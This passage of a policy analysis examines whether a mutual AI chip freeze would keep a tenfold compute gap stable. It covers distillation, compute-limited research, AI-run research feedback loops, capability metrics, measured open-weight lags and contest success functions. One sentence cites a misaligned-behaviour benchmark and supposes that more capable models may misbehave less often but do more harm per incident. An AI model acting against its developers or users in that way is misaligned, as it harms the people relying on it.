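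Only distillation, which here means training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, clearly favours the side with less compute. Epoch AI guesses that it saves several-fold but probably less than tenfold. One of the better pieces of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training process, so six is an upper bound for that case. If "several-fold" means between three and six, we get the following results, each relative to both sides having identical methods:

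| What differs | Side it favours | A ratio of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Probably the larger | No estimate |
| Receiving methods three to seven months late | The larger | 13 to 19 |
| Training on the rival's outputs | The smaller | 3.3 to 1.7 |

A seven-month delay combined with a threefold saving from distillation gives a ratio of 6.3, so the smaller side could do better overall than its chip count suggests. That advantage depends on the larger side, however. If the larger side kept its best models to itself, the ratio would go from 6.3 to 19 without either side adding a chip. Distillation also can't carry the smaller side past its rival, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. (The parties could instead agree to publish their algorithms, which would remove the delay.)

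### Research that needs chips

If the two sides don't share methods, each has to discover its own. The smaller side would fall behind if important discoveries needed more chips than it had. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although some of those needed many chips for testing.

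The transformer is on the list, and its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. An innovation that helps most at large scale can therefore still be developed at a very small scale.

A simple formula shows what would happen if the smaller side could make only a share s of the discoveries. If each discovery contributes equally on a log scale and nobody copies, the ratio after t years is

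(C₁/C₂) × g^((1 − s)t).

If s is one half and efficiency grows threefold a year, the ratio rises from 10 to 17 after one year and to 52 after three. But that value of s is for a cap of eight chips, and the smaller power in a freeze might have two million. Barnett's evidence implies that s is close to 1 for a national stock of chips, and Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

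However, the innovations that need the most compute are requiring more of it over time. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used for innovations overall rose 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still only 0.05% of a stock of two million. At the same rate of growth, it would take another seven years for the median innovation to need a tenth of that stock, and few trends in AI have lasted that long.

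A more serious objection is that the catalogue relies on published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at full scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A country may have enough chips for any one experiment and still be unable to run as many experiments as its rival. However, Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that a smaller power could keep making discoveries, but it doesn't show whether that power would make them as quickly as its rival.

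### When more chips mean faster research

Suppose each side's rate of progress rises with its chip stock to the power 0.3, and the two share no algorithmic advances. A side with ten times the chips then progresses about twice as fast (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Progress compounds, so if the smaller side improves 3-fold in a year, the larger side improves about 3², or 9-fold. The ratio of their effective compute rises from 10 to about 30 over the year, although neither side has added chips.

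The exponent of 0.3 is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the exponent is k and the smaller side improves by a factor of g each year, the ratio r becomes r × g^((r^k − 1)t) after t years. Sharing reduces the divergence. In the right-hand column, the smaller side picks up half of its rival's extra progress, measured on a log scale.

| Exponent | Ratio after one year, nothing shared | Ratio after three years, nothing shared | Ratio after one year, half shared |
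|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 69 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 266 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 12,400 | 33 |

Cunningham and colleagues list the real exponent among the quantities still to be estimated. Attempts to work out how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive. The exponent can be roughly estimated from spending, because if a laboratory spends its money where it does the most good, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more of that input. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves roughly two-thirds for compute. If we guess that 1% more research effort brings 0.45% more progress, the exponent would be 0.3.

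The table probably exaggerates the divergence over several years, because it assumes that discoveries never get harder. In the standard economic model of research, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, discoveries usually do get harder. If they do, and both sides' research effort is constant, the ratio between the two sides' multipliers approaches a limit of (R₁/R₂)^q, where R₁ and R₂ are their research efforts and q is the return to research. The team puts q at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. With ten times the chips and the same number of researchers, the larger side has 10^(2/3), or 4.6, times the effort. Its multiplier could then grow to at most 4.6 times its rival's, which would raise the ratio of effective compute from 10 to at most 46.

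If q is 1, efficiency tripled each year only because research effort did, so freezing the chips that researchers use for experiments should slow progress on both sides.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could undo this slowdown, because better algorithms would give each side better researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues define an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. A chip freeze would come close to holding those inputs fixed.

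The threshold estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. With a return to research of 1, the feedback loop between AI and research sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate such gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% a point.

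Other evidence from AI labs suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared research decisions by people and models, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had recently doubled, as one would expect if all this activity were speeding up research, although more compute could also explain part of it.

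An influential trial in early 2025, however, found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. More recent models beat people at well-defined optimisation problems but often failed at complicated debugging. A laboratory can write eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts that stall, because when AI improves only part of the training process, the rest eventually limits the whole. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It said they could still widen the capability gap within a few years, even if the compute gap stays the same, because companies with more chips can run more AI researchers.

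Even below the threshold, the loop raises the limit on the ratio. In the same model, it increases the exponent from q to q/(1 − G), where G is the strength of the loop and the threshold is G = 1. At 4% a point, G is about 0.28 and the limit rises from 46 to about 85. At 9%, G is about 0.56 and the limit is above 300. The ratio would approach these limits only in the long run, and any copying would lower the limits. Above the threshold, the ratio has no limit in the model.

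### Which feedback loops a chip freeze would cut

Research is only one of the ways in which an early lead can grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment, hardware and income. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. Without the leader's temporary head start, two of the equations are:

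change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λₕ × hardware gap.

When λ is negative, ideas spread and the follower catches up, and when it is positive, better AI helps the leader build even better AI. The β term represents learning from use and counts only deployment that the available hardware can support. The μ term represents reinvestment, as a richer bloc buys more chips. The last term, λₕ, is negative and represents the natural erosion of a hardware lead.

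A chip freeze would hold the hardware gap constant. This would break the reinvestment loop, in which income buys chips, chips support wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology brings in more income. It would not change λ or β. The larger side would still learn more from its wider use of AI, though its chip supply would limit its lead in deployment. If deployment follows hardware and λ is negative, the technology ratio settles at r^(β/|λ|). For example, if β is 0.1 and λ is −0.2, both within the ranges Sytsma considers, a tenfold chip ratio produces a technology ratio of about 3.2. If λ is positive, the technology gap grows without limit, even though neither side is buying chips.

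Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of those cases, and the reinvestment loop was responsible for nearly all the rest. These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a chip freeze addresses only 4% of the problem. Sytsma drew λ from between −0.3 and 0.5, so more than half of the draws assumed self-reinforcing technology. The highest values represent a world in which only the leader has automated AI research. Reinvestment also operates alongside self-reinforcing technology in many of the 96%.

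The simulations of countermeasures are more informative, though none includes a mutual freeze. In the closest one, the follower restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows the leader's research once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of cases with it. A freeze on chips alone would slow research less, so it would probably do no better in the cases with self-reinforcing technology. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that the blocs can deploy it reliably, which makes large gaps easier to reach.

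### A checklist for diverging multipliers

No single measurement would settle whether the multipliers are diverging. An inspector or analyst should take several, beginning when the freeze does and repeating them at least once a year:

- Compare models that the two sides trained with similar amounts of compute. If the larger side's models pull further ahead with each generation, its multiplier is growing faster. This takes dozens of models, given how much efficiency varies within a single company.
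- Test important new methods in a large run and in one a tenth of the size. A saving that is clearly bigger in the large run means that a common method is giving the two sides different gains.
- Record how many months the smaller side needs to reproduce each major method. A steady delay is compatible with a stable ratio, while a lengthening one is a warning.
- Watch who can use the larger side's best models. If it stops offering them to outsiders, the smaller side may lose a several-fold saving from distillation.
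- Ask both sides what share of their chips goes to experiments and to running AI researchers. A ratio of 10 in total chips could be 20 in research chips if the smaller side needs most of its stock to serve customers.
- Estimate how much each new model raises research productivity. Laboratories could run trials, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If the gain approaches 15% per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index on the larger side, annual checks are probably too infrequent.

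## How to convert effective compute into capability

Governments care about effective compute because of what it lets models do, such as write software or find flaws in a network. A capability metric measures how well models perform such tasks. If one power keeps ten times the effective compute of the other as algorithms improve, the capability gap between them may shrink, stay constant or grow, depending on how the chosen metric rises with effective compute.

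### Three metrics and three answers

For loss, the measure of prediction error used earlier, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the formula

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the number of operations in a training run and 1.7 is the irreducible part. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. The larger side's reducible loss is therefore 30% lower than its rival's on the day of the freeze, and it is still 30% lower ten years later. The absolute difference shrinks, however, because it is 30% of a falling number. It halves by the time a common gain has raised both sides' effective compute 100-fold.

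Suppose the smaller side trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and the larger side trains one with 10²⁶. The models' losses differ by 0.043. Gundlach and colleagues convert such differences into the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts better. For these two models, the observer would need about 62 tokens (words or pieces of words). After the 100-fold gain, the observer would need about 126.

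The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves differently because it is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. At the earlier estimate of 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency, a tenfold ratio in compute is worth 15 points, however far both sides advance.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has risen roughly as a power of effective compute, and an exponent of 0.5 fits the older data. At that exponent, a side with ten times its rival's compute has a horizon 3.2 times as long. As algorithms improve, that ratio stays constant but the difference in hours grows.

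The table sets the smaller side's reducible loss at 100 and its time horizon at one hour on the day of the freeze.

| Common gain | Years at threefold growth | Difference in reducible loss | Difference in index | Difference in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 15 points | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 2.1 | 21 | 15 points | 6.8 hours |
| 100 | 4.2 | 15 | 15 points | 22 hours |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 15 points | 68 hours |

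### When the leader keeps buying compute

*Meek Models* is about a different contest, between a company and a small developer that both start with a training budget of $1,000 a year. The company's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, while the small developer's stays the same. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the company's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's 3.9-fold.

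With these numbers, the company's lead, measured in loss, grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because both sides are approaching the same floor and the company, being closer to it, has less left to gain. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057, the lead peaks after about ten years.

In one variation, which is close to a freeze, Gundlach and colleagues assume the company's investment stops growing after five years, when its compute is about 580 times the small developer's. They find that this has little effect on the loss gap. By their formula, the gap five years later is about 8% of the initial reducible loss, compared with 10% if investment had kept growing.

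They also explain why a small difference in loss might hide a large difference in skill. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict those few. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, also changes what the model learns, so human text need not limit its skills.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, ask which metrics behave like loss. They consider any metric P that varies smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it "meek" if, for every pair of growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

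P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t increases.

In words, a leader whose compute grows faster forever still ends up with no lasting advantage on that metric. Any other metric is "mighty".

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper bound is meek. Both sides approach the same bound, so the difference between them must shrink to zero. The standard example is a test scored from 0 to 100%.

For a metric without a ceiling, the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A metric is meek if P / log log C tends to zero, and mighty otherwise. (The theorem also requires the metric's slope against log log C to be eventually monotone, which means that after some point it only rises or only falls.)

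The growth factors in an illustration by Fogelson and colleagues, about 3.8 a year for the follower and 11.4 for the leader, show why the boundary lies there. After t years, the natural logarithm of compute has risen by 1.34t for the follower and 2.43t for the leader, so the gap between the logarithms keeps growing. Their ratio, however, approaches 2.43/1.34, so taking logarithms again gives a difference that settles at ln(2.43/1.34), or about 0.6. The gap in a metric proportional to log log C therefore approaches a constant. Such a metric rises extremely slowly, since going from 10²⁵ operations to 10⁵⁰ adds only 0.69 to log log C.

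### The condition for a frozen ratio

In both papers, the leader's investment keeps growing, which a chip freeze would prevent. The derivation below adapts their proof but does not appear in either paper.

Let x be the natural logarithm of the smaller side's effective compute, and write the metric as f(x). If the larger side has r times as much compute, it is at x + ln r, so the capability gap is

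f(x + ln r) − f(x).

Algorithmic progress increases x but doesn't change ln r. The gap is therefore the metric's rise across a window of fixed width ln r (2.3 for a ratio of 10), which moves to the right as algorithms improve. This rise equals the window's width times the metric's average slope within it.

If the slope is eventually monotone in x, it approaches a limit s, which may be zero, positive or infinite. The gap then approaches s × ln r. The metric divided by log compute also approaches s, because the average slope over a long enough distance approaches the limiting slope. So the gap shrinks to zero exactly when the metric grows more slowly than log compute. It approaches a constant if the metric grows in proportion to log compute, and grows without bound if the metric grows faster.

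A freeze thus moves the boundary from log log compute up to log compute:

| How the metric grows | Gap if the leader keeps investing | Gap if the ratio is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| As log log C | Settles at a constant | Vanishes |
| As the square root of log C | Grows without limit | Vanishes |
| As log C | Grows without limit | Constant |
| As a power of C | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

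The row for log C is probably the most relevant to a negotiator. If the leader's investment tripled every year and the follower's stayed flat, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index would widen by about 7 points a year. A freeze at a compute ratio of ten to one would hold the gap at 15 points.

The assumption about the slope excludes metrics that keep jumping. Imagine a skill that appears in sudden steps of one point, with each step requiring a larger multiple of compute than the last. Such a metric grows more slowly than log compute overall. But the larger side takes every step first, and at threefold growth it then leads by a full point for 2.1 years. (Danger thresholds raise a similar problem.)

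A limit can also be too distant to matter. In a three-year freeze, algorithms improve 27-fold, but the difference in loss is still 60% of its initial size.

### Two measures of the same skill

Bounded and unbounded metrics often describe the same skill. Suppose an AI agent works through a task in steps, and its chance of failing at each step is proportional to its reducible loss. Halving that chance then takes about 90 times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues derive the proportionality from a simple model in which an answer is right only if every token is right.

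Suppose that on the day of the freeze, the smaller side's agent fails on 1% of steps and the larger side's agent on 0.7%. We can compare the two by success rate, by number of "nines" (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), or by the number of steps each has a 50% chance of completing without a failure.

| Measure | Smaller and larger side at the start | Gap | After a 100-fold common gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
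| Success rate per step | 99.00% and 99.30% | 0.30 points | 99.51% and 99.66% | 0.15 points |
| Number of nines | 2.00 and 2.16 | 0.16 | 2.31 and 2.47 | 0.16 |
| Steps completed half the time | 69 and 99 | 30 | 141 and 202 | 61 |

The gap halves, stays the same or doubles, although every row describes the same agents. The model explains why task length has no ceiling but badly underestimates how fast task length rises. With an exponent of 0.155, time horizons would have grown about 1.5-fold a year, but METR found that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. One likely reason is that real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes.

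The gap between two sides can grow for years even on a bounded metric such as success rate. METR reported that models' horizons at 50% reliability were about five times as long as at 80%, which is enough to determine a curve of success rate against task length. The next table applies that curve to two sides whose horizons start at 1 hour and 3.2 hours.

| Common gain | One-hour tasks: smaller and larger side | Gap | 100-hour tasks: smaller and larger side | Gap |
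|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 73% | 23 points | 2% and 5% | 3 points |
| 10 | 73% and 88% | 15 points | 5% and 12% | 7 points |
| 100 | 88% and 95% | 7 points | 12% and 27% | 15 points |

The smaller side would appear to be catching up if tested on one-hour tasks, but falling behind if tested on 100-hour tasks. At threefold growth, the gap on the longer tasks would keep widening for more than six years before eventually closing.

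### How to choose the metric

The right metric depends on what its user values. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who work with coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct at each check. Because the agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, the advantage of a larger model eventually disappears for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest tasks possible at a tolerable error rate, and continues to benefit from larger models.

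One practical way to choose a metric is to compare the value of going from 99% to 99.9% reliability with the value of going from 90% to 99%. If the later improvement is worth about a tenth as much, success rate is a good metric. If they are worth the same, the number of nines is better. If the later improvement is worth ten times as much, task length is better, because that improvement adds ten times as many steps.

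A ministry that uses AI to summarise foreign newspapers would probably give the first answer. An operator of a missile warning system, where each false alarm does serious damage, might give the second. A laboratory that wants AI to run month-long research projects unattended would probably give the third. The two powers in a freeze could use the same models but give different answers, and so disagree about whether the gap is growing.

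Sometimes the harm from each error also changes. Fogelson and colleagues cite a benchmark for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. A more capable model might misbehave less often but do more harm each time. If the harm per incident grows faster than the frequency falls, expected harm rises even as the benchmark score improves.

Chess shows how completely an advantage can disappear on one metric and survive on another. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so a supercomputer adds almost nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. It still helps against other chess programs. (Head-to-head win rates depend on both sides' strength, so they belong with the question of strategic advantage.)

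The larger side can use its extra compute to run more copies of a model more easily than to make each copy more capable. With ten times the compute, it can run ten times as many copies, and output rises in proportion for work that divides neatly among them. Using ten times the compute on a single task is less effective. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that returns diminish sharply in this case, including on METR's time horizon.

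### How well the formulas fit real models

The logarithmic formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on an assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that each benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve as a single hidden capability increases. The paper then solved for the capability that best explained each model's scores. Fogelson and colleagues report that these capability estimates correlate strongly with log compute. The paper's method did not force this correlation, so it is evidence for the logarithmic form.

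Epoch AI publishes index scores alongside estimates of training compute, which allows a rough check of the slope. Three families of models from 2023 each include a smaller and a larger version that share most of their methods. For each tenfold increase in compute, the index rises by 11 points for Llama 2, 15 for Qwen and 20 for Yi. The average is very close to the 15 points used above. These are small, old models, and the uncertainty in a single score is often four or five points, so the slope for a frontier model could easily differ.

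The main evidence on time horizons is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks and inferred others from benchmark scores. If the horizon is a power function of compute, the points should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot.

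The lines were fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest one with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and some of the flattening among the largest models remains.

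Their historical figures also imply an exponent of about 0.5. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew about 3.3-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold. Effective compute therefore grew about 11.5-fold a year while horizons grew 3.3-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.49. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time of closed models' horizons at 5.5 months. If effective compute were still growing at the old rate, the exponent would now be about 0.6, but faster growth in effective compute would explain the shorter doubling time just as well.

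The same paper gives a reason to doubt the threefold yearly gain. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. Under OpenAI's projections, in which spending growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

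A freeze would stop compute growth, so in this model the percentage gain from algorithms would shrink toward zero. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate of threefold a year and the return to research is 1, as in the estimate cited earlier, efficiency would rise by a constant amount each year. After three years it would be up 4.3-fold, rather than the 27-fold that steady threefold growth would give, and the gap in time horizons would grow from 2.2 hours to 4.5 rather than 11. The smaller side would take about eight years to reach the larger side's starting position instead of 2.1. The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which rules out a self-sustaining research loop. If such a loop exists, 4.3-fold is an underestimate.

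### The lag that a tenfold ratio should produce

The lead-time formula can also be used to estimate how far behind a follower with a tenth of the compute should be today, while both sides are still buying chips. Fogelson and colleagues use growth rates of 4.1-fold a year for training compute and 2.8-fold a year for algorithms. Together these raise effective compute 11.5-fold a year, so the lag would be about 11 months.

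Both growth rates are several years old, but the index gives a more recent estimate. Its highest score was 154 in December 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 by November 2026. At that pace, the leader takes about eight months to gain 15 points, which is what a tenfold ratio is worth.

Most measurements of real lags compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly indicates the lag between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached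 93 days earlier.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first five months of 2026, or six under a stricter definition of catching up. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from task lengths. Cybersecurity lags are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

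The last column shows the ratio of effective compute that would produce each lag at 11.5-fold growth.

| Measurement | Lag | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Raschka) | 3 months | 1.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | 4 to 6 months | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| Task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 2.4 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 3.4 to 4.2 |
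| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months | 5.1 to 7.6 |

The sizes of the gaps imply similar ratios of effective compute. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points corresponds to a ratio of about 3.4. Mozilla found that closed models' time horizons were 1.74 times as long as open models', which corresponds to a ratio of about 3 if time horizon grows with the square root of effective compute. On most measures, then, the followers perform as if the leaders had two to four times their effective compute, rather than ten times.

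### Why the measured lags are shorter

The available figures don't support one possible explanation, that the followers have more compute than the national totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

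Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is again speculative. If both companies had used the same methods, GPT-5 should have scored about 16 points higher on the index, but it scored only 2 points higher. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, and threefold yearly progress over that time accounts for 3 or 4 of the 14 missing points. The remaining 11 or so are equivalent to about five times the compute.

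Distillation could account for much of that factor, and faster algorithmic progress could account for some of it, since threefold is a low estimate. Part of the advantage may also not be real. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The lag of eight to ten months on private tests is close to what would be expected from a tenfold ratio.

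The leaders' best models may also be missing from the data. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public benchmark results. Both omissions make the followers look closer than they are.

Chips alone don't determine how models rank. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier when China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, even though American companies have far more chips. A company's skill and the share of its compute it gives to one model can matter more than its country's total compute.

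The date of measurement adds noise to the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and it fell another 29 days behind over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Ergo was 175. A difference of a month between two measurements may be due more to release dates than to compute.

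### What a period of growth can show about a freeze

The recent past resembles a freeze in one respect. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories hasn't changed much. If the index is linear in log compute, a stable compute ratio should give a stable gap on the index. Epoch AI found an average gap of about 7 points between open and closed models from January 2023 to October 2025, and the gap in early 2026 was 8. These figures fit the formula, although better distillation could have offset a widening compute ratio.

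Under a freeze, the follower has no new chips to help it catch up, so every lag becomes 2.2 times as long at threefold progress. A three-month lag grows to almost seven months, and the six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity grows to about 14. An official who expected the pre-freeze lag to continue would underestimate the larger side's lead in time by more than half.

Another problem with the fits is that Whitfill and colleagues compared models that used the same algorithms and different amounts of compute, whereas under a freeze compute stays fixed and algorithms change. Using effective compute assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, but a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss might save more or less than half the compute needed for long tasks.

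A single company's history comes closer to the right experiment. DeepSeek trained V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, and Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took only 27% more compute. V3.2 scored 13 points higher on the index. The extra compute accounts for less than 2 of those points, and the rest corresponds to a sixfold gain in efficiency in one year, twice the rate in the running example. But that year included the shift to models that reason at length before they answer, and DeepSeek could learn from rivals whose compute was still growing.

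## How to judge whether strategic advantage follows the ratio or the difference

A more capable model gives a government an advantage over a rival only to the extent that the rival's models can't match it. Economists study such rivalries with a contest success function, a formula that turns two rivals' resources into each one's chance of winning or share of a prize. Two such formulas are in common use, and they lead to completely different conclusions about what a freeze does.

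### Two formulas for the chance of winning

Most early work used the ratio form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set a second formula, the difference form, beside it. In the ratio form, the larger side's chance of winning is

p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' resources and the exponent m determines how much a given ratio is worth. In the difference form, it is

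p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂))),

where k is the sensitivity to each extra unit. The table applies both formulas to the running example, with m = 1 and k = 0.1.

| Years since the freeze | Larger side | Smaller side | Larger side's chance, ratio form | Larger side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 91% | 71% |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 91% | 94% |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 91% | 99.97% |

If the ratio form describes the contest, the official who says the freeze has preserved the balance is right. If the difference form does, the other official is right, and the smaller side has almost no chance left after two years. The value of k is only illustrative, but changing it affects the timing more than the outcome. If k is a third as large, the same sequence from 71% upwards starts a year later.

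Hirshleifer criticized the ratio form on two grounds. First, it implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. In reality, a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because the victor has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils. Second, military experience suggests that reinforcements help most when they turn a slightly smaller army into a slightly larger one. The difference form is steepest when the two forces are equal, which fits that experience, but the ratio form's steepest point, if it has one, comes while the side being reinforced is still smaller.

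Hirshleifer concluded that the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Those conditions should help a weak side do better than its resources alone would, and on the day of the freeze the smaller side has a 29% chance of winning under the difference form, against 9% under the ratio form. But the difference form also requires the refuge that protected the smaller side that day to be nearly worthless two years later, so it is an awkward model of a long freeze, at least for the conflicts Hirshleifer had in mind.

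### When a common multiplier cancels

The ratio form gives the same result if both sides multiply their resources by the same factor, such as three, while the difference form gives the same result if both add the same amount, such as five units. Shared algorithmic progress multiplies both sides' effective compute, so the first property is the relevant one.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain how Skaperdas derived the ratio and difference formulas in 1996. A few general conditions imply that each side's chance of winning is f(C) for its own resources, C, divided by the sum of f(C) for all sides. If multiplying every side's resources by the same factor must leave the chances unchanged, f has to be a power of C, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to every side's resources must leave the chances unchanged, f has to be an exponential, which gives the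 difference form.

Later work describes formulas that fall between the difference and ratio forms. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes every formula that satisfies a mixture of the two properties. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, connects the forms through how much one side must add to offset an increase by the other. If the smaller side adds one unit, a rival with ten times as much must add one unit under the difference form and ten under the ratio form. Hwang's elasticity, ρ, is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and it can take any value in between.

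It follows from Hwang's definition that multiplying both sides' resources by A multiplies the logarithm of the larger side's odds by A^(1−ρ). If the larger side starts with a 91% chance of winning and algorithms improve threefold each year, then after three years its chance is still 91% if ρ is 1, but 96% if ρ is 0.9 and over 99.99% if ρ is 0.5. The odds therefore stay constant only in the ratio form, where ρ is 1, though they change little during a short freeze if ρ is close to 1.

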